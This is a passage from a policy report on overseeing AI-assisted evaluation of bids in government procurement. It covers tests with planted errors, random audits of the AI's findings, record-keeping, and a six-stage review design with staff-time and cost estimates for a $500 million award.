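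The agency could also plant false findings in the AI's output and count how many the evaluators catch. Gosciak and colleagues' experiment shows that this method can measure both how often evaluators catch errors and how often they reject good advice. It is less clear whether it keeps evaluators alert. A single test is also imprecise. If evaluators catch 6 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent, so agencies should combine results from several tests. Using an old competition is safer than using a live one, where a planted error might end up in the award decision. A one-day test with six evaluators costs about $6,000, including preparation.

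Random audits are cheaper. If 5 percent of the AI's findings are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false finding. Checking those 60 carefully takes ten hours and costs $1,000. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, its staff also recheck their screening tool's work. An auditor should also check some randomly chosen pages of the proposals, because a sample of findings can't show what the AI missed.

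Keeping the prompts and outputs costs almost nothing. George Mason University recommends recording which outputs the evaluators accepted or rejected. The experiment with the analysts is a strong reason to do so, because people's own accounts left out most of the AI's influence. If the record contains no rejections, planted errors or an audit can help establish whether the evaluators were really checking.

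Finally, reviewers need the power and time to overrule the tool. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Nevada's plan to investigate referees who disagree with its AI would add this kind of effort. An agency can remove the imbalance by requiring a short reason for accepting a finding as well as for rejecting one. Two weeks of the SSA's time costs $8,000, and the delay adds $100,000 if each week of it costs $50,000.

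### A design for a $500 million award

The following design combines these methods for the four bids. Software checks page limits and missing forms, and an official reviews any rejection. In *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, Almeida (2026) considers these software checks a good use of AI. Cost analysts work separately. Six evaluators work in pairs, one pair for each of the three non-price factors.

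| Stage | Who | What they read and do | What the agency keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test, before bids arrive | The six evaluators | Check AI findings from an old competition, including 20 planted errors | Tool version, instructions, errors caught, good findings rejected |
| 2. First reading | Each evaluator alone | Read the sections on their factor in all four bids, without AI output | Dated findings and provisional ratings |
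| 3. AI reading | The contracting officer runs the tool | The tool lists facts with page references, but no ratings and no winner | Unedited output |
| 4. Comparison | Each pair | Compare their findings with the tool's, open the cited pages, look for contrary passages, then settle the ratings | Who accepted, changed or rejected each finding, and why |
| 5. Audit | A specialist from outside the board | Recheck 60 random findings and any that could change the winner | Errors found and what the board did about them |
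| 6. Decision | The SSA | Read the board's report, prices and disputed pages, write a provisional choice, then read the best case for the runner-up and question the evaluators | Provisional choice, questions, final reasons |

Suppose the tool reports that one company has no night shift and cites page 140. The evaluators open that page and see that it describes only the day shift. They search the rest of the proposal and find the night crew on page 212, so they reject the finding and record that page number. If they can't tell whether the crew is large enough, they record that instead of guessing, and the contracting officer can raise it in negotiations. If the auditor finds even one invented fact in the sample, the board rechecks all 240 findings, which costs another $4,000.

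The tool gives no ratings because evaluators are most likely to defer to it on subjective questions. For a similar reason, the SSA makes a provisional choice before reading the case for the runner-up. Nobody seems to have tested this last step in source selection, so an agency should treat it as a sensible precaution, not a proven remedy. The design also satisfies Tillipman's four conditions for using AI, as long as evaluators actually get the time it allots them.

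The six stages take about 360 hours of staff time: 60 for the test, 120 for the first reading, 80 for the comparison, 20 for the audit and 80 for the SSA. That time costs $36,000. The process might also take five weeks longer than signing an AI draft immediately, and at $50,000 a week the delay would bring the total to $286,000. If a wrong award would cost $30 million, the process breaks even if it prevents about one wrong award per hundred procurements, after subtracting any it causes.

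When people read every bid first and the AI mainly catches what they missed, the AI saves little reading time. That seems acceptable for four bids, but an agency with 500 would have to screen them first, perhaps as the La Caixa foundation does, rejecting a proposal as weak only when two experts agree with the AI.

The agency should also act on the results of stage 1. If evaluators reject many of the tool's correct findings, the agency can let a factual finding stand unless someone cites a passage that contradicts it. If evaluators repeatedly miss most of the planted errors, their approval is not a safeguard, and the agency should improve the tool or keep it out of the competition.
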